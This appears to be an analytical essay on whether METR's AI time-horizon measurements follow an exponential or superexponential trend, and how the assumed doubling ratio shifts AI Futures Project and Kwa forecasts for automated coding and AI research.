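Doubling the time horizon takes less growth in effective compute if the number of hard steps grows more slowly than task length. Length doesn't always add difficulty. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), video length had too little effect on question difficulty for METR to infer a time horizon. If the number of hard steps grew with the logarithm of task length, each doubling would require the same addition to n_M, and therefore less and less growth in log effective compute. The horizon would still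 stay finite. If the number of hard steps levelled off at N, an AI with n_M = N would have an even chance of completing arbitrarily long tasks, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. An infinite 80% horizon would take four times as much effective compute.

Ord's model leaves out recovery from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out failures on easier steps. Ord suggested combining the two by having the AI face a series of steps of varying difficulty, but Hilton thinks the data are too noisy to fit the extra parameters.

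Hilton also argues, based on how AIs are trained, that each doubling of task length should require the same proportional increase in compute. If tasks are twice as long, an AI gets feedback half as often, so it needs about twice the compute to learn from the same amount of feedback. Length here means how much the AI has to produce before it gets feedback. Hilton assumes that the time people need grows at a similar rate, but calls this assumption speculative.

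Recent AI progress in mathematics has made Hilton less sure. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had observed that the time humans need to solve the problems AI could solve was growing about tenfold a year, from five seconds for school maths to about 100 minutes for Olympiad problems. On that trend, he expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in perhaps 2028, but he says it happened much sooner. Hilton wants a careful study of whether the trend really broke. If it did, he would consider that substantial evidence against his argument, because human time might be growing faster than the amount of work AI has to do between rounds of feedback.

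### Why AI research may be different

The LessWrong writer who made the point about work trials still finds it plausible that horizons will grow more superexponentially in AI research than in other fields. AI companies may be unusually able to split their work into small tasks. The writer also guesses that few of these companies' projects last much more than a year, because the field moves so fast, and that most last less than six months.

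Shorter projects reduce the horizon AI needs, but they don't make each doubling of the horizon easier. Starting from one hour, a one-year project is about 11 doublings away and a ten-year project about 14. On an exponential trend with a doubling every 5.5 months, AI would reach the one-year horizon about 18 months before the ten-year horizon.

Each doubling of the horizon could take less effective compute in AI research if experiments expose mistakes early. In the 50-week example, catching 99% of bad weeks instead of 90% made the horizon about ten times longer. But some ideas work in small experiments and fail in a large training run, and an AI that builds on one could lose months of work.

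## What the measurements can and cannot show

METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before, but several curves fit them about equally well. These include the constant-ratio curve, a single switch to a faster exponential, and a temporary speedup that ends in a year or two. The measurements are too noisy to tell these apart. For most of 2026 they were also unreliable above 16 hours, and the curves have hardly begun to diverge at that point.

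### How fast the horizon has doubled

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for the 50% horizon of 196.5 days for models released since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 is the same as on METR's older set of tasks, although the points lie slightly further from a straight line on a log scale. Either a bend in the trend or noise could cause this.

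METR then found a mistake in its statistical model. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. This hardly changes the speed-up, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and horizons doubled about eight times between the start of 2024 and late 2025. Even if the newest model's horizon fell by the full 20% and the oldest model's did not change, the doubling time since 2024 would rise only from 88.6 days to about 92.

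In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The three doubling times from January look like a constant ratio, since 130.8 is 67% of 196.5 and 88.6 is 68% of 130.8. But d compares each doubling with the one before it, while METR's three periods overlap and all end with the same models. A single change of slope produces a similar pattern:

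| Models released since | METR's doubling time (days) | One change of slope (days) | Constant-ratio curve, d = 0.88 (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196.5 | 191 | 194 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 111 | 123 |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 91 | 103 |

In the third column, the horizon doubles every 8.5 months until the end of 2023 and every 3 months after that. In the last column, the doubling time is 11.7 months in early 2019 and shrinks by 12% with each doubling. Both columns are illustrations that assume effective compute grew steadily and developers released models at even intervals until November 2025. Each column misses one of METR's figures by two or three weeks, so these errors give no reason to prefer either column. A temporary gain would produce the same numbers as a change of slope until the gain ended.

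### Possible causes of the speed-up

The most common explanation for the recent faster growth in time horizons is the scaling-up of reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on compute. While that share is small, a company can spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning without raising its total spending much, but once the share is large, that spending can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

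The speed-up also appears outside METR's own tasks. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, for science questions, maths contests and software. This fits the explanation that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, since it works best where a program can check the answer, as in maths and coding.

If reinforcement learning is the cause, it may have made effective compute grow faster by raising software efficiency, without changing how much growth in effective compute each doubling requires. A method would change the curve only if it improved performance on long tasks by more than its general gain in efficiency explains.

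Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to grow superexponentially, but its best guess is that this index rises linearly with log effective compute. If so, the index can serve as a rough gauge of log effective compute.

The index has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. When horizon growth goes from threefold to tenfold a year, horizons double about 2.1 times as often. The number of doublings per index point therefore rose by only about 10%, which is well within the error of these estimates. If the index tracks log effective compute, faster growth in effective compute would explain nearly all of the speed-up in horizons, leaving very little for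 a doubling ratio below 1 to explain. However, a gain specific to coding and maths could have raised both measures.

The further acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic since October 2025 also concerns this index. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the acceleration if only Anthropic's public models are counted. Including its unreleased models makes that explanation hard to sustain and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* reports that AI may account for 80% of the acceleration. METR's researchers call that figure uncertain, and such feedback is not evidence about d.

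titotal thought that the speed-up since 2024 was weak evidence for the particular curve in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project agreed in December 2025 that it was not strong evidence, and said that it relied more on its conceptual arguments.

### How hard the curves are to tell apart

Suppose a forecaster knows that the next doubling takes 5.5 months of progress at the recent rate, but not whether d is 0.92 or 1. After 27 months of such progress, the constant-ratio curve (d = 0.92) has completed six doublings and the exponential (d = 1) about 4.9. Starting from one hour, the horizon reaches 64 hours on the first curve and 30 hours on the second.

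That is a factor of about two, which is also the usual error in either direction, according to a note for METR by one of the original paper's main authors. With that error, a measured horizon of 45 hours could reflect a true horizon anywhere from about 22 to 90 hours, which would fit both curves. Recent errors are larger. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

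In practice the forecaster doesn't know the first doubling time either and has to estimate it from the same data. An exponential that doubles every 4.5 months also reaches 64 hours after 27 months. Over those 27 months, it stays within a factor of 1.3 of the constant-ratio curve.

Extending the measurements over more doublings helps much more than adding models. If models were spread evenly over the six doublings, each with an independent error of a factor of two in either direction at 95% confidence, it would take around 80 of them for the bend in the curve to be twice its standard error. Over twelve doublings, the bend is about four times as deep, and five models would be enough. METR's errors are partly shared because every model attempts the same tasks, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the error bars suggest.

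METR's time horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 16 hours, almost 15 doublings, so a bend of this size should be visible in the full record. But a change of slope in 2024 also bends the trend, and so does an error that grows with task length. For most of its longer tasks, METR has only estimates of how long they take humans, not measured times. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, has pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. If the estimates were double the true times for the longest tasks and correct for short ones, the error would add one doubling, as much as the difference between d = 0.92 and d = 1 in the example.

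Another weakness is the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, also on LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics are public, so a company could improve its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even without meaning to.

METR reports in the FAQ on its measurements that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. In its simplest form, a hyperbola is proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is that date. The horizon doubles whenever the time left until t* halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This is the constant-ratio curve with d = 0.5. Ruling it out provides little evidence about d = 0.92, which is far closer to an exponential.

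*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent Bayesian reanalysis on LessWrong, reaches the conclusion in its title. A commenter adds that estimates of 80% horizons already depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

Jacob Hilton considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons or similar recent data. His claim is about what such a fit can predict, and he sets aside the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, which could make horizons grow superexponentially in time. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that he mostly agreed that the historical data provide little evidence, though he gave them slightly more weight. He expects a superexponential for conceptual reasons and thinks current measurements hardly distinguish it from an exponential.

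A forecaster can accept Hilton's 5% as a judgement about the data and still give the curve more weight overall. The extra weight has to come from the arguments about infinite horizons and shared skills rather than from the measurements.

### Running the curve backwards

Forecasters can also test a curve by extending it into the past, which they call backcasting. If d is 0.92 and the next doubling takes 5.5 months, then the doubling ten steps earlier should have taken 5.5/0.92^10, or about 12.7 months.

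The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That is about 10.6 doublings in 72 months. With a doubling time of 5.5 months at the end of that period, the same growth would have taken 97 months on the constant-ratio curve, 25 more than it actually took, and 58 months on an exponential, 14 fewer.

Either curve fits if the doubling time in 2025 was different. Assuming log effective compute grew steadily, every curve in the table below passes exactly through both models. The last column extends each curve by another year.

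| d | Doubling time at GPT-2's horizon (months) | Doubling time at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon (months) | Predicted 50% horizon a year later (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.96 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.92 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.88 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 28 |
| 0.85 | 13.2 | 2.4 | 360 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval includes the predictions for d = 0.92 and d = 0.88, but excludes 360 hours and the 2.8 hours that a single exponential since 2019 would give.

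This is some evidence that the trend has steepened, though the starting points also have errors. It is not evidence for a constant ratio, because an exponential that began in 2024 and doubled every 88.6 days would have risen from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes to about 14 hours in a year, which is closer to METR's estimate than any curve in the table.

Backcasts rule out much lower values of d. With d = 0.7, a curve passing through both models would have reached an infinite horizon in April 2025. The AI Futures Project chose a median of 0.92 partly because values such as 0.7 produce poor backcasts.

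titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backwards in 2025 and found that its superexponential version fitted METR's past measurements badly, while its exponential version looked reasonable. When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise with Lifland's settings, it got a similar result. The main cause turned out to be a bug.

The bug was in the model's progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. The multiplier was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when AI became a superhuman coder. The code raised it by a constant percentage for each month of progress, so it was 3.06 halfway. The same rule soon puts the multiplier below 1 when the model is run backwards from the start. If the superhuman coder is 60 months of progress ahead, the multiplier 60 months of progress before the start would be about 0.14, as if AI had cut research to a seventh of its normal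 speed.

Lifland had meant to apply the constant percentage only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The multiplier is then 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1 in the past. The bug had made past doublings take too long, which hurt the superexponential version, whose past doublings were already long, but helped the exponential version, because its assumed doubling time was shorter than the historical average.

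With the bug fixed, the superexponential version fitted the past much better. The exponential version fitted the three earliest models worse but did better from 2024 onwards. The AI Futures Project says the good superexponential fit was largely luck, because the project had not tested the backcast before publishing.

It also gives less weight to models before GPT-3.5, and to some extent to GPT-3.5 itself, because their horizons come from a separate set of very short tasks. This is reasonable, since a 2-second horizon is hard to interpret, but it removes the evidence that best separates the curves. The range from GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes to 16 hours covers only eight doublings.

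Newer models can also be used to test superexponential forecasts. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 20 for the best earlier models. A commenter replied that the superexponential line in *AI 2027*'s graph reached four hours by the end of the year. In November, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

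The line in the graph did not come from the forecasting model, so its apparent failure is not clear evidence against the superexponential. The AI Futures Project later found that it had drawn the line with the wrong formula, which made it too steep in 2025. The model starts at 15 minutes, and its first doubling takes 4.5 months. After eight months of progress without any speed-up in research, its superexponential curve reaches about 54 minutes, and an exponential with the same start and first doubling reaches about 51. Both are about twice the measured horizon. These overestimates suggest that 4.5 months was too short for the 80% horizon, but they provide almost no evidence about d.

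The AI Futures Project also treats the earlier results that seemed to support its graph as evidence mostly about doubling speed. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was the longest METR had measured, so a forecaster who tracked 50% horizons would have drawn the opposite conclusion about speed from the same model.

### How soon an observer could detect acceleration

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) calculates how many advances an observer would need to see to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential progress. In its model, ideas arrive at random and each one multiplies AI capability by the same factor. The average wait between ideas stays the same if progress is steady, but if progress is accelerating, each idea shortens the average wait for the next one by a fixed ratio.

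This is the constant-ratio curve with random waits, but in calendar time. The acceleration comes from AI doing AI research, so detecting the acceleration would not show that doublings of the horizon take less and less effective compute.

If the average wait shrinks by a factor of e^(−ℓ) with each idea, and ℓ is small, an observer who accepts a 5% risk of error either way needs about

n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

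ideas. The effect of acceleration on the waits builds up with every idea, so the evidence grows roughly as ℓ²n³. Observing twice as many ideas gives about eight times as much evidence.

Li and colleagues apply this to an illustrative case in which capability initially doubles every 4.5 months or so:

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until detection (months) | Average time then left before infinity (months) |
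| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, an observer can detect acceleration while most of the time before the model reaches infinity is still left, but if it comes in a few large jumps, the observer detects it only shortly before that point.

Real observers would do worse, because the test assumes an observer who sees every idea and knows both the initial rate and the exact strength of the possible acceleration. Li and colleagues expect an observer who doesn't know the initial rate to need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test that uses a fixed number of ideas is reliable.

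The formula can be applied to the horizon by treating each doubling as one idea. With d = 0.92, ℓ is about 0.083 and n is about 17 doublings. In the worked example, those doublings would take 52 of the 69 months before the curve becomes infinite, and the horizon would grow from one hour to about 65 working years. This is only a rough guide, because the model's waits between ideas vary far more than METR's doubling times appear to, but its observer also measures the waits perfectly.

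Li and colleagues also recall that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. Even a record that long could not show that population would keep following the curve until that date.

### The ceiling near 16 hours

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for an upper limit on its estimate. The estimate's interval, from 5 to 66 hours, spans almost four doublings. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

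Sixteen hours is two working days, and the disagreement is mostly about longer tasks. In the worked example, the horizon grows from one hour to 16 in 19.5 months if d is 0.92 and in 22 months if d is 1. Variation in release dates could easily hide that 2.5-month gap. The gap grows to 13 months by the time the horizon reaches 512 hours.

If the arguments for easier doublings are right, the effect would also appear mainly above the measurement ceiling. Lifland expects it to become substantial for tasks of weeks to months. In the example where AI's error rate falls towards the human rate, the trend was almost exponential up to 368 hours and then rose steeply. An exponential trend up to 16 hours would therefore be expected both in that example and if there were no singularity.

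The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 begin to cover this range. Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, and timing people on them would be slow and expensive, since a one-month task takes each person about 167 working hours. Cunningham's problem applies again to estimated lengths, because if researchers overestimate the lengths of month-long tasks by more than those of day-long ones, an exponential trend will appear to bend upwards in the same range where a superexponential one would.

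The added tasks may also test a narrower set of skills than real projects of the same length. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI keeps improving faster on tasks whose results a program can check, the horizon trend measured on those tasks could bend upwards while the trend for research that depends on judgement does not.

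## How forecasts use the curve and how far it moves their dates

The AI Futures Project uses the constant-ratio curve to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs before it can take over an AI company's coding. An exponential trend gives a larger estimate and a later date. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, switching to an exponential trend delays the Automated Coder by about five years. The delay can be much longer with settings that require a longer horizon.

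### What the curve does in the AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 gets from METR's measurements to an Automated Coder in five steps:

1. Project how effective compute would grow if only people did AI research.
2. Look up the effective compute on that path at each AI's release date. This turns the trend of horizon against date into a trend of horizon against effective compute.
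3. Extend that trend, using d, until the horizon reaches the length that an Automated Coder needs.
4. Read off the effective compute at that point. This is the requirement for an Automated Coder, and users can add a further gap to it.
5. Decide how the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute. The share follows an S-curve that has to match the estimated speed-up from AI today and reach 100% at the requirement.

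The simulation then runs forward with AI's help included, and the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute meets the requirement.

Suppose the horizon is one hour today, the first doubling takes 5.5 months of progress, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years. With d = 0.92, reaching that horizon takes 45 months of progress and about 10,000 times today's effective compute. With d = 1, it takes 69 months and about 1.6 million times today's effective compute.

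The model uses the horizon curve only to date the arrival of the Automated Coder, which in this example comes at 45 months. The horizon keeps growing after that and becomes infinite at 69 months, but it no longer affects the results. From the Automated Coder's arrival onward, progress depends mainly on how good AI is at choosing and interpreting experiments.

A higher d also delays the Automated Coder indirectly. It stretches the S-curve in step 5, so AI can do less of the coding at any given effective compute and speeds up research less.

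In the first two steps, the model assumed until August 2026 that today's rate of progress was what people would have achieved without AI. If AI already speeds up research, effective compute is growing faster than the human-only path shows, and each doubling of the horizon requires more effective compute than step 2 implies. The AI Futures Project corrected the assumption because it made the forecast date for the Automated Coder too early.

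A commenter on the December post questions whether the horizon should be a function of effective compute. He thinks a straight line in time is the better forecast until AI is close to automating coding, and points out that Moore's law fits less well as a function of investment and revenue than as a function of time. Another commenter cites a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time. The two predictors were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially, as compute has.

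### The earlier model behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* model of April 2025 used the curve in a similar way, but with separate alternatives for its shape. Lifland gave superexponential and exponential growth 45% each. He now thinks superexponential growth is more likely than he did then, and the December model replaced the weights with a range of values for d. The median value of d is 0.92, so superexponential growth is now the central case.

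With Lifland's median settings, the *AI 2027* model puts the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and 20 months later, in September 2028, if it is exponential. The gap is larger in months of progress, since raising the time horizon from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 37 months on the superexponential curve and 73 on the exponential one. The calendar gap is smaller because the model assumed that AI would speed up research several times over before it became a superhuman coder, so the extra months of progress would pass quickly.

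The December model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than January 2027, even though both dates assume superexponential growth. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change in the model | Added delay |
| --- | --- |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of doubling times and other settings | 1 year |
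| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments now limits research | 1 year |

The largest item comes partly from a mistake in the old model, which implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, even though new ideas get harder to find. Correcting this also makes d matter more, because when AI helps less, people have to cover more of the extra progress at their own pace.

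### How far d moves the dates

Several people have changed d and reported the effect, but their results are hard to compare because they started from different settings. The default settings have also changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in late January, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the model's website now starts from Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's.

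*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a METR note by Thomas Kwa, gives the widest range.

| Who changed d | Other settings | Change in d | Milestone | Change in date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A LessWrong writer | Website default, probably Lifland's | 0.92 to 1 | Superintelligence | July 2034 to after 2045 |
| The same writer | The website's "handcrafted 2027" settings | 0.85 to 1 | Superintelligence | December 2027 to November 2034 |
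| Kokotajlo, in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | His own, December 2025 | His superexponential value to 1 | Automated Coder | 2029 to 2034 |
| Kwa, for METR | Not stated | Not stated, but the late date is for d = 1 | Automated Coder | 2028 to 2049 |

The first row probably uses Lifland's settings because Kwa's note, written after the switch, gives the model's date for superintelligence as about mid-2031.

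At d = 1, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034 in one row and in 2049 in another. A user on the EA Forum got 2042 with the same d, and Kokotajlo later gave 2035 for his own settings. Differences this large probably come mainly from the required horizon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for it was three years, while Lifland's was about 125. Kwa thought both were far longer than AI would need before experiments and research judgement replaced coding as the bottleneck, and Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years.

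The table gives the months of progress needed to get from a one-hour horizon to longer ones. D is again the progress needed for the first doubling.

| Required horizon | d = 0.92, D = 5.5 | d = 1, D = 5.5 | d = 0.92, D = 4 | d = 1, D = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 working year | 41 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| 3 working years | 45 | 69 | 32 | 50 |
| 125 working years | 53 | 99 | 39 | 72 |
| Infinite | 69 | Never | 50 | Never |

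With D at 5.5 months, changing d from 0.92 to 1 adds 24 months of progress if the Automated Coder needs a horizon of three years, and 45 months if it needs one of 125 years. The choice of d therefore matters much more to forecasts that assume a very long horizon.

The delays in the forecasts are longer still, because the extra progress falls in years when compute is growing slowly. Kwa approximates the AI Futures compute forecast with growth of 2.6 times a year until 2029, 2 times in 2030 and 1.25 times by 2058. By then, the logarithm of compute is growing less than a quarter as fast as it does until 2029. If progress runs at half the recent pace, 45 extra months of progress take 90 calendar months.

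### Trading d against the other settings

Kwa also noticed that d changed how long superintelligence took to follow the Automated Coder, from 2.7 years at d = 0.90 to more than four at d = 1. He asked why, since the horizon was supposed to matter only before the Automated Coder. A member of the AI Futures team guessed that d worked mainly through the starting date, because compute grows more slowly in later years. To check, the team member delayed the Automated Coder in several ways and compared what followed:

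| Change to the default settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |
| Required horizon at its maximum, d at 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 |
| The same, with a doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 |

The gap is about four years in every row, which supports the guess. The first two rows also show that different settings can give nearly the same result. In the worked example with a 125-year requirement, d = 0.99 with a first doubling of 5.5 months takes 91 months of progress, and d = 0.92 with a first doubling of 9.5 months takes 92. You can therefore infer little from an Automated Coder date alone about which curve a forecaster believes in.

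Raising the required horizon is a weaker substitute. The team member could not push the Automated Coder to 2040 with this change alone, even at the maximum requirement. On the constant-ratio curve, the singularity caps the delay. With d = 0.92 and a first doubling of 5.5 months, even an infinite requirement is only 69 months of progress away. This cap is the only way the infinity itself affects the forecast.

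A faster exponential can also produce most of the superexponential's effect on Kokotajlo's date. With a four-month doubling time and his other settings unchanged, an exponential gives an Automated Coder in 2030, a year after his superexponential forecast. The gap is also small in the worked example, where reaching the three-year horizon takes 50 months of progress on that exponential and 45 on the superexponential with a 5.5-month first doubling.

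### Whether a change in d should move the date

All these comparisons hold the required horizon fixed while d changes. A commenter on the December post argues that this can be a mistake, because d describes how the horizon depends on effective compute, not how much effective compute it takes to automate coding.

In the commenter's example, there are four levels of effective compute, and today's AI is at the first. AI reaches a certain long horizon at the fourth level if the horizon grows exponentially, but at the second if it grows superexponentially. Suppose a forecaster expects an Automated Coder at the fourth level and then learns that the horizon grows superexponentially. AI will reach the long horizon sooner, but the Automated Coder won't necessarily arrive sooner unless the ability to automate coding depends on compute in the same way as the horizon.

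The AI Futures team replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an Automated Coder. This is a good answer if the forecaster chose the three-year requirement by asking what an AI with that horizon could do. But it is weak if three years was just the horizon that the exponential trend gave for an AI of about the right ability, because switching curves should then change the requirement too, and the date might hardly move.

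After giving his 2034 date, Kokotajlo also says he isn't sure he should have kept his other settings fixed, because he would interpret horizons differently on an exponential trend. If he lowered the requirement from three years to one, the exponential would need 60 months of progress instead of 69. Holding the requirement fixed therefore probably overstates the effect of d, though nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

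Kwa offers another reason to doubt the latest dates. In the discussion of his note, he assumed that AI could do 37.5% of the work at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier. If that share keeps rising along the same S-curve as horizons lengthen, AI would do 95% of the work at a horizon of about 14 years, far below Lifland's 125 years. This would rule out some of the latest dates even if d were 1. But both starting percentages are guesses, and a member of the AI Futures Project replied that there was very little evidence about either.

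### What the 2026 updates did with d

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier without announcing any change to d. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months, but after METR revised its measurements and new models continued the fast trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

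In the worked example with d = 0.92, Kokotajlo's two changes reduce the distance to the Automated Coder from 45 months of progress to 30. The shorter doubling time accounts for about 12 of the 15 months removed.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked what could change the forecast further. One answer was that much shorter timelines would be likely if METR's trend proved very obviously superexponential on tasks that take people weeks, months or years. The forecast's default trend is already superexponential, so such evidence would matter mainly by showing that d is below 0.92 or by ruling out values near 1.

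In August, the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on d. It called the disagreement over superexponential growth and the uncertainty about which horizon, if any, is enough for an Automated Coder huge weaknesses of the horizon method. It added two other ways to estimate the requirement, one by extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue and the other by extrapolating coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. The final forecast combines all three methods and gives uplift the most weight.

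The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, this growth would take just under 19 months. The shape of the curve moves the date less than in the worked example because uplift minus 1 needs only about four more doublings, while the horizon there needs 11 to 18.

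Most of the uncertainty is now about the starting point. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound on today's uplift, based on a METR study that he and METR both think understates the uplift. From that value, the part above 1 would have to double about nine times, and the Automated Coder would arrive almost two years later than in his median case.

The trend in uplift is no easier to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median from some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The AI Futures Project thinks the expected steepening of uplift near the Automated Coder matters much less than a superexponential trend does for horizons.

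All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, since all three rely on the same forecast of effective compute. The AI Futures Project also says that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his. Even without these problems, the agreement wouldn't support d = 0.92 in particular.

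The new methods also did not settle the disagreement between the two forecasters. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an AI that matches top experts had not moved closer together. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### Kwa's model without horizons

Kwa built a smaller model because he thought horizons were too poorly defined to determine d. The METR note replaces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with eight and leaves out horizons altogether. Two equations do most of the work:

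dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(CS) − ln E½))

S is software efficiency, C is compute and L is human labour. The product CS is effective compute. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do is f, which rises along an S-curve and equals one half when effective compute is E½. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so if AI can do 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute to research, and β measures how quickly further efficiency gains get harder to find.

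The parameter v links effective compute to automation, as the horizon trend does in the AI Futures Model. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes an increase in effective compute by a factor of e^(1/v), and Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2.

A rough calculation of Kwa's date starts from the middle of his ranges, where AI can do 37.5% of tasks at the start of 2026 and 1/v is 2.85. Reaching 99% then takes about two million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in 5.7 years, in late 2031. Automation brings the date forward, while slower compute growth and harder research push it back. The median date in his simulations is 2032.

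Kwa deliberately made several conservative assumptions. In his model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and he calls the AI Futures Model's ceiling of 105% somewhat arbitrary. He also leaves out research judgement beyond the human level. A forecast of nearly complete automation in the early 2030s therefore doesn't require a superexponential horizon, although automating 99% of all AI research is a different milestone from an Automated Coder.

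The uncertainty that d represented remains after d is removed. In the rough calculation, varying 1/v alone across Kwa's range moves the date from about the start of 2029 to the spring of 2034. That spread is much narrower than the one from d, but the inputs are educated guesses drawn from other models and from asking around. One of the methods Kwa suggests for improving the estimate of v uses time horizons, which could bring back some of the old uncertainty. A member of the AI Futures Project thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's forecast.

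### When compute growth sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues keep the horizon but use the exponential trend. Because software progress in their model depends only on compute for experiments, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows at half its past rate, the horizon also grows at half its past rate. The ratio in brackets is estimated from OpenAI's history between 2018 and 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate. Adding human researchers to the model doesn't change the result if staff growth slows along with compute growth.

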